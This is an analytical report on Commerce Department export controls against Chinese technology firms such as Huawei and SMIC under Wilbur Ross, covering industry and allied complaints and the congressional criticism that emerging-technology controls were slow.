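# Wilbur Ross's China technology export controls: the criticism and the legacy

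## The controls Commerce imposed under Ross, 2017 to January 2021

Wilbur Ross was US Secretary of Commerce from February 2017 to January 2021, nearly all of Donald Trump's first term. His department controls exports of commercial goods, including those with military uses, and under Ross it used that power against China's leading technology companies. In 2019 it put Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, on a trade blacklist. In 2020 it also required a US licence for chips that factories in Taiwan and elsewhere made for Huawei with American tools. Chip companies and some allies complained that these controls went too far, while members of Congress complained that the department was slow to control new technologies and too ready to grant licences. The argument continued after Ross left office because the Biden administration used the same legal tools in its October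 2022 controls on AI chips.

### The agency and its tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce agency, writes and enforces these controls, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS can restrict who buys a product only if the product is "subject to the EAR". Goods of US origin generally are, wherever they are located. The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* (2020) describes two ways foreign-made goods can also come under the EAR. They may contain more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25 percent, or they may fall under the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad from specified US technology, software or equipment.

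An export licence is the government's permission for a particular export. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy. Under case-by-case review, it starts with no presumption for or against the application. Under a presumption of denial, the application will probably fail unless the applicant makes a strong case that the deal will not harm national security, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *SMIC, 60 More Entities Added to the Entity List* (2020).

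Exporters need a licence to send specified items to the foreign companies, institutes and people on the Entity List. Listing requires "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so, but it doesn't require proof of a crime. Cordell Hull (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, traced the list back to 1997, when it mostly held front companies and people involved in weapons proliferation. Hull, who was acting head of BIS in 2019 and 2020, saw the move to large multinational companies as the real change. Ross's figures support that view. In July 2019, in *Remarks by U.S. Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*, he counted 182 additions since the start of 2017, of which 49 were Chinese, 49 Russian and 20 Pakistani. The Chinese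 additions stood out because of the size of one of the companies.

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Trump signed on 13 August 2018, gave BIS permanent authority to control exports. It replaced an expired statute that presidents had kept in force through emergency powers. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and wait for comments, so the agency could bring the rules described here into force at once. It also required the government to identify and control emerging and foundational technologies, a task that later brought the department into conflict with Congress.

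### Huawei on the Entity List

On 16 May 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 destinations outside the United States to the Entity List. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a federal indictment in New York that charged Huawei with 13 counts, including supplying Iran with American goods, technology and banking services without a licence. BIS listed the affiliates, including Huawei's chip design unit, HiSilicon, because it expected Huawei to use them to get around the listing. Anyone sending these companies any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, however ordinary, then needed a licence, and applications faced a presumption of denial.

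Four days later BIS issued a temporary general licence that let companies keep servicing existing Huawei networks and handsets, and exchange information about security flaws, without applying for a separate licence for each deal. Ross said the licence ran for 90 days because customers needed time to find new suppliers and Commerce needed time to work out long-term measures for phone companies that relied on Huawei.

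The 90-day licence ended up lasting almost fifteen months. In August 2019 BIS extended it to 18 November and listed another 46 Huawei affiliates, as the law firm Cooley's *Commerce Department Extends Huawei Reprieve, Adds 46 Affiliates* (2019) records. A further notice, which Visual Compliance's *Temporary General License* (2019) reproduces, moved the expiry date to 16 February 2020. Later extensions moved it to 15 May and finally to 13 August.

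By then BIS had asked the public whether to keep the licence, and it summarised the replies in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). All thirteen companies and trade associations wanted to keep it, while the other twelve commenters, who were private individuals or anonymous, were highly critical of it. The companies had a practical point, since some commenters estimated that as many as a quarter of rural American carriers used Huawei equipment. BIS let the licence lapse anyway, making permanent only the provision on cybersecurity research and vulnerability disclosure.

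### Why the listing leaked

The original listing required a licence only for items subject to the EAR, and Hull testified that companies could simply move production offshore. An American chip company with a plant in Asia could supply Huawei from that plant without a licence, as long as the chips stayed under the content threshold and outside the direct product rule.

Huawei could get around the controls through its chip designer, HiSilicon, which could design a chip with American software and then hire a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to produce it on American machines outside the United States. A senior Commerce official told reporters in May 2020 that Huawei's workarounds relied mainly on such offshore foundries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Increases Restrictions on Huawei, Issues Direct Product Rule Changes* (2020).

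The foreign direct product rule already existed, but it was too narrow to help. It applied only when the American technology, the finished product and the destination country all qualified. The legal alert *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions* explains that both the American input and the foreign product had to be items that Washington controls for "national security" reasons. That group was fairly small and sensitive, and it did not include everyday electronics.

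After the May 2019 listing, a Taiwanese foundry could still use American machines to make a phone processor designed by HiSilicon and deliver it to Huawei without a US licence, provided the chip's US content was below the 25 percent line. The chip was made in Taiwan, so it was not of US origin. The machines stayed in the factory and did not count as content. An ordinary phone processor was also not sensitive enough to fall under the old direct product rule.

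For the same reasons, a Taiwanese company that designs a chip for its general catalogue and makes it on the same machines can also sell it to Huawei without a licence, whereas an American company shipping a comparable chip from Texas needs one.

### May 2020: chips made to Huawei's designs

BIS changed the rule on 15 May 2020. It left the old version in place and added a branch that applied only to certain customers, whom it marked with a "footnote 1" on the Entity List. At that point the footnote covered Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates and nobody else. Under the text in the Federal Register (2020), a foreign-made item needed a licence if the seller knew it was going to one of these companies and it met either of two descriptions:

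- **Paragraph (a), American software or technology.** Huawei or a listed affiliate produced or developed the item, and the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software. A circuit layout that HiSilicon draws up with American design software is an example. The layout itself is an "item", even before anyone makes a chip from it.
- **Paragraph (b), American equipment.** A plant outside the United States made the item with essential equipment that is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software, and the item derives from Huawei's or an affiliate's own technology or software, such as a chip design.

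The details made this rule broader than it looks. The specified technologies cover much of electronics, computing and telecommunications, including categories that only the United States controls, according to Akin Gump. Testing machines count as essential equipment, and a machine built in China can also count if its maker used the specified American technology. *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei* (2020), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, works through that case. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which BIS may infer when a seller deliberately avoids the facts, so a foundry could not protect itself by declining to ask.

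The HiSilicon processor now needs a licence under paragraph (b) because HiSilicon designed it, the foundry's machines are American, and it is going to Huawei. The application faces a presumption of denial, but BIS allowed a grace period of about 120 days for chips already in production on 15 May.

The catalogue chip still needs no licence, even though it is made on American machines and sold to Huawei, because Huawei had no part in the design. ArentFox Schiff gives a similar example, a Taiwanese chip based on the work of a client's own engineers, and concludes that the EAR does not stop its sale to Huawei.

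Ross defended the change by pointing to what he called Huawei's "indigenization effort", which still depended on American technology. His argument explains why the rule covered chips Huawei designed, but not why Huawei should remain free to buy equivalent chips from other companies, as it could for three months.

### August 2020: the design condition goes

The amended rule took effect on 17 August 2020. According to the law firm Orrick's *U.S. Expands Export Restrictions Against Huawei* (2020), it was meant to stop Huawei from buying foreign chips to replace those it could no longer have made. BIS was also responding to public comments on the May version. Chip companies had complained that several parties often contribute to one design, so sellers could hardly tell when a product counted as Huawei's. They suggested exempting items that Huawei had not wholly or primarily developed. BIS agreed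 that the design test was hard to apply, but removed it instead of adding the exemption. Paragraph (b) now covered chips from a plant with the relevant equipment "no matter from whose design", and paragraph (a) lost its design condition as well.

Commerce replaced it with a test of Huawei's role in the deal. A seller needed a licence, even when selling through a middleman, if it knew that Huawei or a listed affiliate was a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, consignee or end user. It also needed one if it knew that the item would go into, or help to produce or develop, any part or equipment that Huawei made, bought or ordered.

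The foundry that made the HiSilicon processor needed a licence in May and still needed one in August. From August, the maker of the catalogue chip needed one too, because it used American machines and sold to Huawei. If its chip could support only equipment below the 5G level, such as a 4G phone, BIS reviewed the application case by case. Otherwise the presumption of denial applied.

An industry association asked BIS to exempt older technology, such as radio chips made by processes on the market since 2011 or earlier. BIS refused, saying the government needed to review every transaction. It also argued that the new rule was fairer, because foreign sellers had been free to supply Huawei with goods that competitors under US jurisdiction needed a licence to ship, and both would now face the same policy. The same notice added 38 more Huawei affiliates, many of them cloud-computing units, bringing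 the total to 152.

### Military end users and SMIC

Unlike the direct product rules, which dealt with named companies, a rule of April 2020 dealt with a type of customer. Since 2007 exporters had needed a licence for certain items meant for military use in China. The new rule, as Hull describes it, extended the requirement to military end users, so the buyer's identity could matter even if the product had a civilian purpose. It also covered more items, set a presumption of denial, and applied to Russia and Venezuela as well as China.

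Exporters could not easily tell which Chinese customers counted as military end users. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages the transfer of civilian technology to the armed forces, which blurs the line between commercial companies and military suppliers. In December 2020 BIS published a list of 102 military end users, 57 of them Chinese. It warned that the list was not exhaustive, so exporters still had to investigate customers who were not on it.

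That same month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip foundry, and ten related companies to the Entity List, effective 18 December. According to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), the reasons were military-civil fusion and evidence of SMIC's dealings with "entities of concern" in China's military industry.

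Commerce restricted SMIC less severely than Huawei. Suppliers needed a licence for everything subject to the EAR, but the presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at advanced nodes, which the notice defines as "10 nanometers and below, including extreme ultraviolet technology". Commerce reviewed applications for all other items case by case. A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer one. Extreme ultraviolet light prints the finest patterns.

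Much of the rule's reach depends on the word "uniquely". A senior Commerce official told reporters that case-by-case review was for nodes above 10 nanometers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The Federal Register text is looser because it sorts by item. A machine that can serve both old and advanced production lines is arguably not uniquely required for either, so it would get case-by-case review even if SMIC wanted it for its most advanced chips. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* noted at the time that the rule did not settle which items were uniquely required.

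### Who made the decisions

Ross ran the department that drafted and enforced all of these controls, and he defended them in public. There is much less evidence that he personally originated any of them.

An interagency body, the End-User Review Committee, decides which companies are on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds a company by majority vote, so Commerce could be outvoted on a new listing, and it removes one only by unanimous vote. BIS attributes the listings of Huawei and SMIC to this committee, without saying how the departments voted.

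The White House was closely involved in decisions about Huawei. The Jerusalem Post's *China's Huawei, 70 affiliates placed on US trade blacklist* reported that Ross, announcing the listing, said Trump backed it. Trump was also behind the softening that followed. In July 2019 Ross told exporters that Commerce would grant licences for Huawei where there was no threat to national security, and he presented this as carrying out the president's directive from the G-20 summit. He added that the presumption of denial still stood, so exporters had to reconcile the two statements.

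Other parts of the government acted against SMIC before Commerce did. The law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 60 Companies to Its Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) recounts that the Defense Department had already labelled SMIC a Chinese military company, and that in November 2020 Trump had banned American investment in companies with that label.

The direct product rules are the closest thing to Commerce's own work, since BIS wrote them under its ECRA authority. But State Department officials helped present the May 2020 version to the press. When BIS explained why it had rejected a cut-off for older chips, it wrote that "the U.S. Government" had considered the idea before the May rule came out and decided against it.

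## Complaints from industry and allies, and Ross's replies, 2019 to 2021

Two months after Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List, the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai interviewed 16 member companies about the new controls. Most agreed that the government had a legitimate security concern about Huawei, but they objected to the cost of the controls and to how Commerce introduced them. Much larger trade groups soon raised the same objections with Ross.

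### Lost sales

Rechtschaffen and Niu (2019), in *Reappraising Export Controls for a New Era of U.S.-China Relations*, reported for the chamber that most companies supplying Huawei had stopped all dealings with it until Commerce explained what they could still sell. Some went back to selling it goods that were not of US origin but still lost revenue. One manufacturer said Huawei had turned to other international suppliers.

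A chip company that earned about a third of its revenue in China explained why even a temporary stop could do lasting damage. Chip buyers fix the manufacturing process early to prevent later changes to the product. A supplier that misses the first round of bids while waiting for a licence can't join when the licence arrives. These accounts show how a company could lose business, but they provide little evidence of how much the industry lost. The companies were anonymous, and the chamber uses such reports in its lobbying.

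The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip makers, paid Boston Consulting Group to estimate the total. Varas and Varadarajan (2020), in *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, started from 2018, when American companies earned $49 billion, or 22 percent of their revenue, from Chinese device makers. They divided the chip market into 32 product lines and asked who else could supply each one:

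- If a well-established supplier outside the United States had at least 10 percent of world sales, they assumed that Chinese buyers would replace between half and all of their American purchases.
- If there were only small alternative suppliers, which together had at least 10 percent, they assumed that buyers would replace 30 to 40 percent.
- If American companies had more than 90 percent of the market, they assumed no replacement at all.

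They then projected two outcomes over three to five years. If the existing Entity List restrictions stayed in place, American companies would lose 8 percentage points of world market share and 16 percent of their revenue. If Washington banned sales to all Chinese customers, the losses would be 18 points and 37 percent, and South Korea would probably overtake the United States within a few years.

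In the first projection, blocked sales to listed companies account for only $8 billion of the $36 billion in lost revenue. Another $19 billion, more than half the total, rests on a forecast that Chinese companies not on the list would drop American suppliers in case they were listed next. Most of the rest comes from American companies cutting research as their revenue fell. The projection also counts all American sales to listed companies as lost, wherever the goods were made, although offshore sales continued and Commerce was already granting some licences.

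Varas and Varadarajan found that the median revenue of the top American chip companies fell by between 4 and 9 percent, year on year, in each of the three quarters after the Huawei listing. Many of the companies cited the trade conflict as a significant factor. But median revenue growth had already dropped from 10 percent to about 1 percent by late 2018, months before the listing, so the listing can't have caused the whole decline.

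The projected loss of market share did not happen. SIA put the American share at 47 percent in a September 2021 release, which I-Connect007 carried as *New Report Highlights Strength of U.S. Semiconductor Industry and Continued Challenges* (2021). The share was 50.4 percent in 2024, according to Converge Digest's *U.S. Semi Industry Sets Sights on $701B Market with Historic Reinvestments*. It reached 53.4 percent in 2025, the highest since 1984, according to SIA's research director in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026).

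| | 2018 | Projected with Entity List restrictions | Projected with a complete ban | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share of world chip sales | 48% | 40% | 30% | 53.4% |
| Revenue of US chip companies | $226 billion | $190 billion | $143 billion | $425 billion |
| Their research spending | $40 billion | $30–35 billion | $16–28 billion | $76.8 billion |

Market share is the fairest comparison because the projections measured losses against a 2018 market that has since grown by about two thirds. The rise in share doesn't prove that the controls did no harm to American companies, which might have sold even more without them. LaRocca attributes the recent growth largely to demand for AI, which the 2020 study did not model. The study's most serious warning, that the United States would lose its lead to South Korea, remains untested because it applied only to a complete ban, which Washington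 never imposed.

Ross did not deny that the controls would cost companies money. In his July 2019 speech to exporters, he thanked them for helping to defend the country "with the least damage necessary to your short-term revenues". He argued that future American prosperity depended on keeping a strategic advantage in advanced technology, and that it was wrong to trade sensitive intellectual property for access to a foreign market, "however lucrative that market might be".

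This is a reasonable answer to a company complaining about a bad quarter, but a weaker one to SIA, which did not accept that short-term revenue and long-term advantage were separate. American chip companies spend 17 to 20 percent of their revenue on research, and SIA's president, John Neuffer, argued in a December 2019 letter to Ross that lost sales in China would therefore eventually mean worse American chips. In his speech, Ross did not estimate how much revenue the industry could lose before its research suffered. Later events have fit his position better than SIA's forecast, though mostly because of an AI boom that neither side had accounted for.

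### Slow licences and little warning

In early November 2019, four months after Trump promised to let companies resume some sales to Huawei, Commerce had still not granted a licence, according to WITA's *Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross says licenses for US companies to sell*. Ross said the department had received 260 requests, "frankly more than we would've thought", and that licences would come "very shortly". Security Today's *Commerce Secretary* (2019) quotes him advising applicants to assume denial, "even though we will obviously approve quite a few of them". A letter published by Senator Hawley's office shows that senators, by contrast, objected to the promise of approvals.

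Commerce began issuing decisions later that month. Ross said in an interview that it had received "290-something" requests and was sending some applicants approvals and others letters warning that it intended to refuse them (Leonard and King, 2019, *Some Huawei U.S. Suppliers Get Commerce Okay to Resume Business, Others Denied*). Microsoft received a licence. TechCentral reported in December that it was unclear who else had received one or how Commerce had decided.

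All 16 companies in the Shanghai interviews also complained that rules arrived without warning. One technology company learned of the Huawei listing overnight, stopped goods that were already on the road or at sea, and removed Huawei from its shipping system. In June 2019 more than 25 business associations made a milder request. In a letter that appears in USTelecom's *Business Community Urges Secretary Ross to Allow Sufficient Time for Input*, they asked Ross for 90 days to comment on planned controls on foundational technologies and thanked him for extending an earlier comment period. Commerce published the notice in August 2020, and SEMI, the trade group for makers of chip equipment and materials, filed its comments more than ten weeks later, on 9 November, so industry got most of the time it had asked for.

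In late 2019 officials were considering tightening the Huawei rules so that foreign-made goods would need a licence if more than 10 percent of their content was American, instead of 25 percent. In a letter of 5 December, Neuffer asked Ross to drop the idea, and above all not to issue it as a final rule before anyone outside government had seen it. A Commerce spokesman replied that Ross had met SIA and "heard their views".

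The lobbying may have had some effect. In February 2020 Trump told reporters that people were "getting carried away" with proposed restrictions on chip makers, and SEMI sent him a letter of thanks. The content threshold did not change, and the May 2020 rule was narrower than SEMI had feared because it covered only chips based on Huawei's own designs. But although the trade groups could get meetings with Ross, BIS put that rule into force without first publishing a draft. In August it removed the design condition, and the Semiconductor Industry Association said in its *SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes* (2020) that it was "surprised and concerned" by the sudden change.

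On 25 January 2021, five days after Ross left office, SEMI's president, Ajit Manocha, set out these grievances in full in a letter to Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's nominee for Commerce Secretary. In the letter, which Reuters obtained and Rappler reported, he described licensing delays as de facto denials and asked her to clear the backlog. He also complained that Commerce had, without consulting industry, restricted sales to more than 100 companies it linked to foreign militaries.

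Manocha's point about delay matches what the chip company in Shanghai had said about bids, since a licence that arrives after the customer has chosen a supplier is of little use. His complaint about consultation was slightly overstated. SEMI said the letter asked for a public inquiry that would give industry its "first formal opportunity" to comment on the rules, but SEMI had filed comments on the May 2020 rule that July, and BIS had responded to industry comments in August. It would have been fairer to complain that the invitation to comment came after the rule had taken effect.

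Exporters were making the same complaints five years later. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed technology exporters between January and March 2026, and the US-China Business Council ran its own survey that July. Both samples were small. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* draws on 31 substantive responses, about two thirds from the chip industry. Of the respondents, 56 percent said reviews averaged more than 180 days, against a legal limit of 90, and 54 percent said they had lost business because of delays. The council's survey, reported in Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, also had 31 respondents, and only about 20 of them answered some of the questions. Two thirds had licences pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had waited one to two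 years.

CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer its survey, which SIA and SEMI helped distribute. The official averages for BIS are much lower, at 38 days in 2023 and 62 days in 2025, but they cover exports to every country, and China cases are among the hardest. The averages suggest that the 2026 slowdown is new rather than a continuation of Ross's backlog. Several companies told CSIS that BIS had been a model agency until recently, and most of those answering the Business Council said that similar licences had taken one to three months before Trump's second term.

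Ross replied that Commerce would grant licences where there was no threat to national security, and it did grant some. But he did not commit the department to a timetable in these replies, which was what a company waiting to bid most needed.

### American rules for foreign factories

An export control that only one country imposes may do the target little harm. If a Chinese phone maker can replace an American chip with an equivalent one from South Korea, it loses only the difference in price or quality, while the American company loses the whole sale and its Korean rival has more money for research. The argument fails when nobody else makes the product, because the buyer then has to go without or spend years developing its own.

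Varas and Varadarajan estimated that in 2018 Chinese buyers had established suppliers outside the United States for 73 percent of their chip demand. The other 27 percent included the most advanced processors. For the companies on the Entity List, American chips with no immediate substitute made up only 10 to 15 percent of demand. In its Mate 30 phone, released four months after the listing, Huawei replaced American parts that had made up about 15 percent of the chip content.

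The foreign direct product rule changes this calculation, because a Korean or Taiwanese chip maker that depends on American tools needs a US licence too. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, explicitly assumes that Washington does not use the rule. In its model, business lost by American companies could go to rivals in China, Europe, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The Boston Consulting study had similarly assumed that, under a complete ban, foreign suppliers would keep their American tools and be free to sell to China. Two months after the study appeared, Commerce began to restrict such sales to Huawei.

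This shifted SEMI's concern from chips to the machines that make them, because a foundry that wanted to keep Huawei as a customer now had a reason to buy non-American equipment. In March 2020, while the rule was still a proposal, SEMI (2020) warned that it could affect more than $21 billion of American equipment sales. That figure covered all expected American sales to chip factories outside the United States that year, about 40 percent of a $53 billion market, so it measures how much business was exposed rather than predicted losses. In an August statement, SEMI reported that $17 million in sales to companies unrelated to Huawei had been lost by July. That was a small fraction of the exposed business, but the May rule had been in force for only two months.

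In its January 2021 letter, SEMI said that competitors were advertising their goods as "free from US export controls". It attached charts to show that nearly every type of American chip equipment had a competitive foreign alternative. Such alternatives would weaken the rule, but making an advanced chip takes around 1,500 steps, and a foundry that can replace all but one of its American machines still needs the licence. The rule could therefore hold for some years while giving foreign toolmakers a strong reason to develop the missing equipment.

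SEMI has members around the world, and its objections covered foreign companies as well as American ones. It warned that any factory using American equipment on Huawei's orders would have to stop and apply for a licence, or remove the American machines from those production lines. Foreign toolmakers that used American components could be covered too. SEMI later said the August 2020 rule had unintentionally covered some production and test equipment made abroad. These were companies' complaints, and they don't establish what the Japanese, South Korean, Taiwanese or European governments thought. SEMI wanted Washington to agree common controls with the Netherlands, Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and the Dutch and Japanese later adopted their own.

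The May 2020 rule also changed the policy of an ally, Britain. In January 2020 Britain had decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of its 5G networks, outside the most sensitive core. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already examined the changes Huawei made to its products after the 2019 listing and judged that it could manage them. The NCSC reassessed after the new rule threatened to force Huawei to rebuild its equipment with chips made without American technology. In a statement quoted in Technology Decisions' *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G*, the agency said Britain "can no longer be confident" of guaranteeing the security of such equipment.

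In July 2020 the British government announced it would remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. It expected the removal to delay 5G by two to three years and cost phone companies up to £2 billion, according to TechHQ's *Huawei to be stripped from UK 5G networks by 2027*. The UK government's *Legal notices issued to 35 UK operators as government responds to consultation* (2022) still gave the American rule as the reason.

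Hull, who ran BIS when it wrote the rule, told Congress's China commission that the rule had paid "almost immediate dividends" in Britain. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, listed it first of two apparent causes of Britain's reversal. Washington had spent months trying to persuade allies that Huawei was a threat, but the British agency changed its advice because the American rule made Huawei's future equipment harder to vouch for. British phone companies paid for the consequences. Britain's decision to stop buying from Huawei did not meet SEMI's request that other countries restrict what their own companies sold to China.

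In his July 2019 speech, Ross had promised something closer to SEMI's position, saying that when new controls seemed necessary, Commerce "seeks public input, and strives for multilateral agreements". The 2020 Huawei rules took effect without a draft for public comment or matching controls abroad. Ross has a better case on his statement that Commerce would try not to "just transfer revenue from the U.S. to foreign firms". Chip makers had complained that foreign rivals would take their sales, and the August 2020 rule restricted those rivals too, which helped American chip makers but put American toolmakers at some risk.

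Hull later conceded more to the critics than Ross had. He testified in 2023 that the United States could no longer control a wide range of goods alone and expect to keep them from its adversaries, and that controls had to take account of what other countries could supply. He said the United States should work with allies where possible and be "unilateral where we must", and that national security should take priority in close decisions.

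### Huawei as a bargaining chip

Some of the companies in Shanghai found the controls hard to explain to Chinese customers, who thought Washington was using Huawei as leverage in the trade war. The timing gave them grounds for suspicion. Trump softened the restrictions after meeting Xi Jinping in June 2019, and in August, according to the timeline in Rechtschaffen and Niu, Bloomberg reported that Washington was holding back licences after China stopped buying American farm goods. Ross said publicly that Commerce decided licences on national security grounds. His reply did not answer the complaint, because Commerce did not publish its reasons for individual decisions and companies could not see why one application succeeded and another failed.

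Ross has said little about the question since. His 2024 memoir, *Risks and Returns*, is largely about his business career, and the Washington Examiner's review, *In his memoir, former Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross explains why he*, describes no argument about export controls. In April 2025 an interviewer for Forbes (2025) asked him about new limits on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which the company expected to cost it $5.5 billion. Ross talked about tariffs and China's dependence on exports, but not about the cost to Nvidia. When asked whether Trump was using semiconductors to bring China to the table, he replied that "every trade discussion ends up being a negotiation". He was speaking about another administration, so the remark is poor evidence of why Huawei licences were slow in 2019. It is also very different from his assurance to exporters that year that the test was whether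 a sale threatened national security.

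## The charge that Commerce was too slow and too lenient, 2018 to 2021

Members of Congress told Ross that Commerce moved too slowly, while chip companies told him it moved too fast. Both could be right because they were talking about different kinds of control. Commerce could restrict a named company overnight, as it did with Huawei. But in 2018 Congress had also asked for controls on new technologies, whoever bought them, and the department had made much less progress on those.

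### What section 1758 ordered

Section 1758 of ECRA required the president to set up a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies. Roughly, emerging technologies are new ones whose uses are still taking shape, and foundational ones are established technologies that other important products depend on. A technology qualifies only if it is essential to national security and absent from the older control lists, which cover weapons, nuclear equipment and goods that the United States and its partners control together.

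Once the agencies identify a technology, Commerce must control it, at a minimum by requiring a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The State Department must then propose the same control to the international groups that coordinate export rules. If a group hasn't adopted it after three years, the US government may decide whether to keep the control without that group's support.

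Section 1758, as written in the U.S. Code, sets no deadline for identifying technologies. It doesn't explicitly require a published list either, though nearly everyone in the dispute spoke of one. It does require a public comment period, which BIS skipped for the Huawei rules, and this partly explains why those rules came so much faster. But section 1758 also allowed interim controls, so Commerce could control some technologies before it had identified them all.

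The order mattered for investment too. Congress passed ECRA together with a law that strengthened the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led body that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Investors must notify CFIUS of certain deals involving "critical technologies", which include anything identified under section 1758. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on BIS Decision to Change Terminology, Dodge Statutory Responsibility*, Michael McCaul, the committee's senior Republican, says Congress gave up a plan to let CFIUS review American companies' joint ventures abroad, and in exchange Commerce was to identify and control these technologies.

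*Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cited an estimate that American AI start-ups took in just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. The figure covers investment from every country, not just China. If Commerce had finished its list of emerging technologies, investors would probably have had to report some of those deals. But CFIUS can review unreported deals, so the missing list reduced its early warning more than its power to act. In May 2020, CFIUS stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic suits, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors, although Commerce had not yet decided whether robotics was an emerging technology.

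### Two years of notices

In November 2018, three months after the law passed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public how to define an emerging technology. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 broad categories, including AI, quantum technology, robotics and hypersonics, with 45 examples. The AI examples included speech recognition, machine translation and "AI chipsets". Companies, academics and others sent 246 responses.

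The first control on AI software came in January 2020, when BIS began to require a licence to export, anywhere except Canada, software specially designed to train a deep neural network to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite pictures. The control was temporary, and BIS renewed it for another year in January 2021, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021). Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) noted at the time that the control did not seem to be part of the section 1758 effort.

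Congress had also wanted an advisory committee of outside experts to meet at least every 120 days. BIS began recruiting members in August 2018. The committee first met under its new mandate in May 2020, 21 months later, and by June 2021 it had met only twice more. Choosing its 19 industry and academic members was the secretary's job, so this delay can be traced to Ross more directly than most of the others.

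In June 2020 BIS finally described items it was controlling as "emerging technologies". They were precursor chemicals, which can be used to make chemical weapons, and single-use chambers for growing biological material. Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) explained that the controls also carried out a decision of the Australia Group, in which some 40 countries coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. Controls on AI and robotics were still only "expected soon", according to DLA Piper's *First emerging technologies identified and controlled for export in the EAR* (2020).

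Commerce moved more slowly on foundational technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) appeared in August, two years after ECRA, and named no such technologies. BIS mentioned chipmaking equipment, lasers, sensors and underwater systems as possible examples and asked the public how to define the term. It received 54 comments and had published nothing further by June 2021. That October, nine months after Ross left, BIS was still asking for comments on brain-computer interfaces, one of the 14 categories from 2018 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021).

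### The critics' case

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, wrote to Ross on 18 November 2019. In their letter, included in the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Schumer Urge Commerce Department to Implement Export Controls* (2019), they contrasted Commerce with the Treasury, which had already drafted its rules under the companion investment law. They said AI and quantum computing could be "key components of future warfare" and asked whether Commerce had any interim controls ready, or whether companies were still exporting these technologies as freely as before the law.

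The senators also asked about section 1759, which gets less attention but did have a deadline. It gave Commerce 270 days, until May 2019, to review its licensing rules for countries under arms embargoes and act on the results. Commerce was late, but in April 2020 it tightened the controls on military users in China, as the senators had suggested, which was a better answer than it ever gave them on section 1758.

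Rafaelof's report came out in June 2021, five months after Ross left office. She concluded that Commerce had "to date, failed to carry out its responsibilities", and that companies could still export technologies that a final list might cover. It was a staff report and did not commit the commissioners. She accepted that not all 45 examples necessarily deserved controls. She also noted that BIS had asked for five more staff for the job in its 2021 budget, which is a small number for work covering AI, biotechnology and quantum physics.

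Two weeks later, ten Republican senators led by Cotton wrote to Ross's successor, Gina Raimondo. They complained that Commerce had controlled only a "limited set" of emerging technologies and had not even proposed a list of foundational ones (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Colleagues Call on Department of Commerce to Implement Export Control Laws*, 2021). They warned that Congress might hand export controls to another department.

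These critics proved that Commerce was slow, but the letters and the staff report contained no specific example of an export that had helped China's military and that a timely list would have stopped.

### Ross's three dozen technologies

Ross's answer to the charge of delay was that the department had already controlled "more than three dozen emerging technologies", as he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Highlights Commerce Actions Supporting Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies*. The statement is undated but almost certainly comes from October 2020. It welcomes a White House strategy that Thompson Hine's *White House Releases Updated Critical and Emerging Technologies List* (2024) places in that month, and it refers to a comment period still open until 9 November.

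The list had exactly 37 items, 24 of which were chemical weapons precursors. The other 13 included microwave transistors, suborbital spacecraft and the cultivation chambers. Some matched the 2018 categories or related to advanced chips, such as machine tools that combine 3D printing with computer-controlled cutting, and technology for finishing wafers for 5-nanometre chips. But the only item explicitly about AI was the geospatial software, which BIS had not presented as a section 1758 control when it issued the rule. The list included post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, but not quantum computers themselves.

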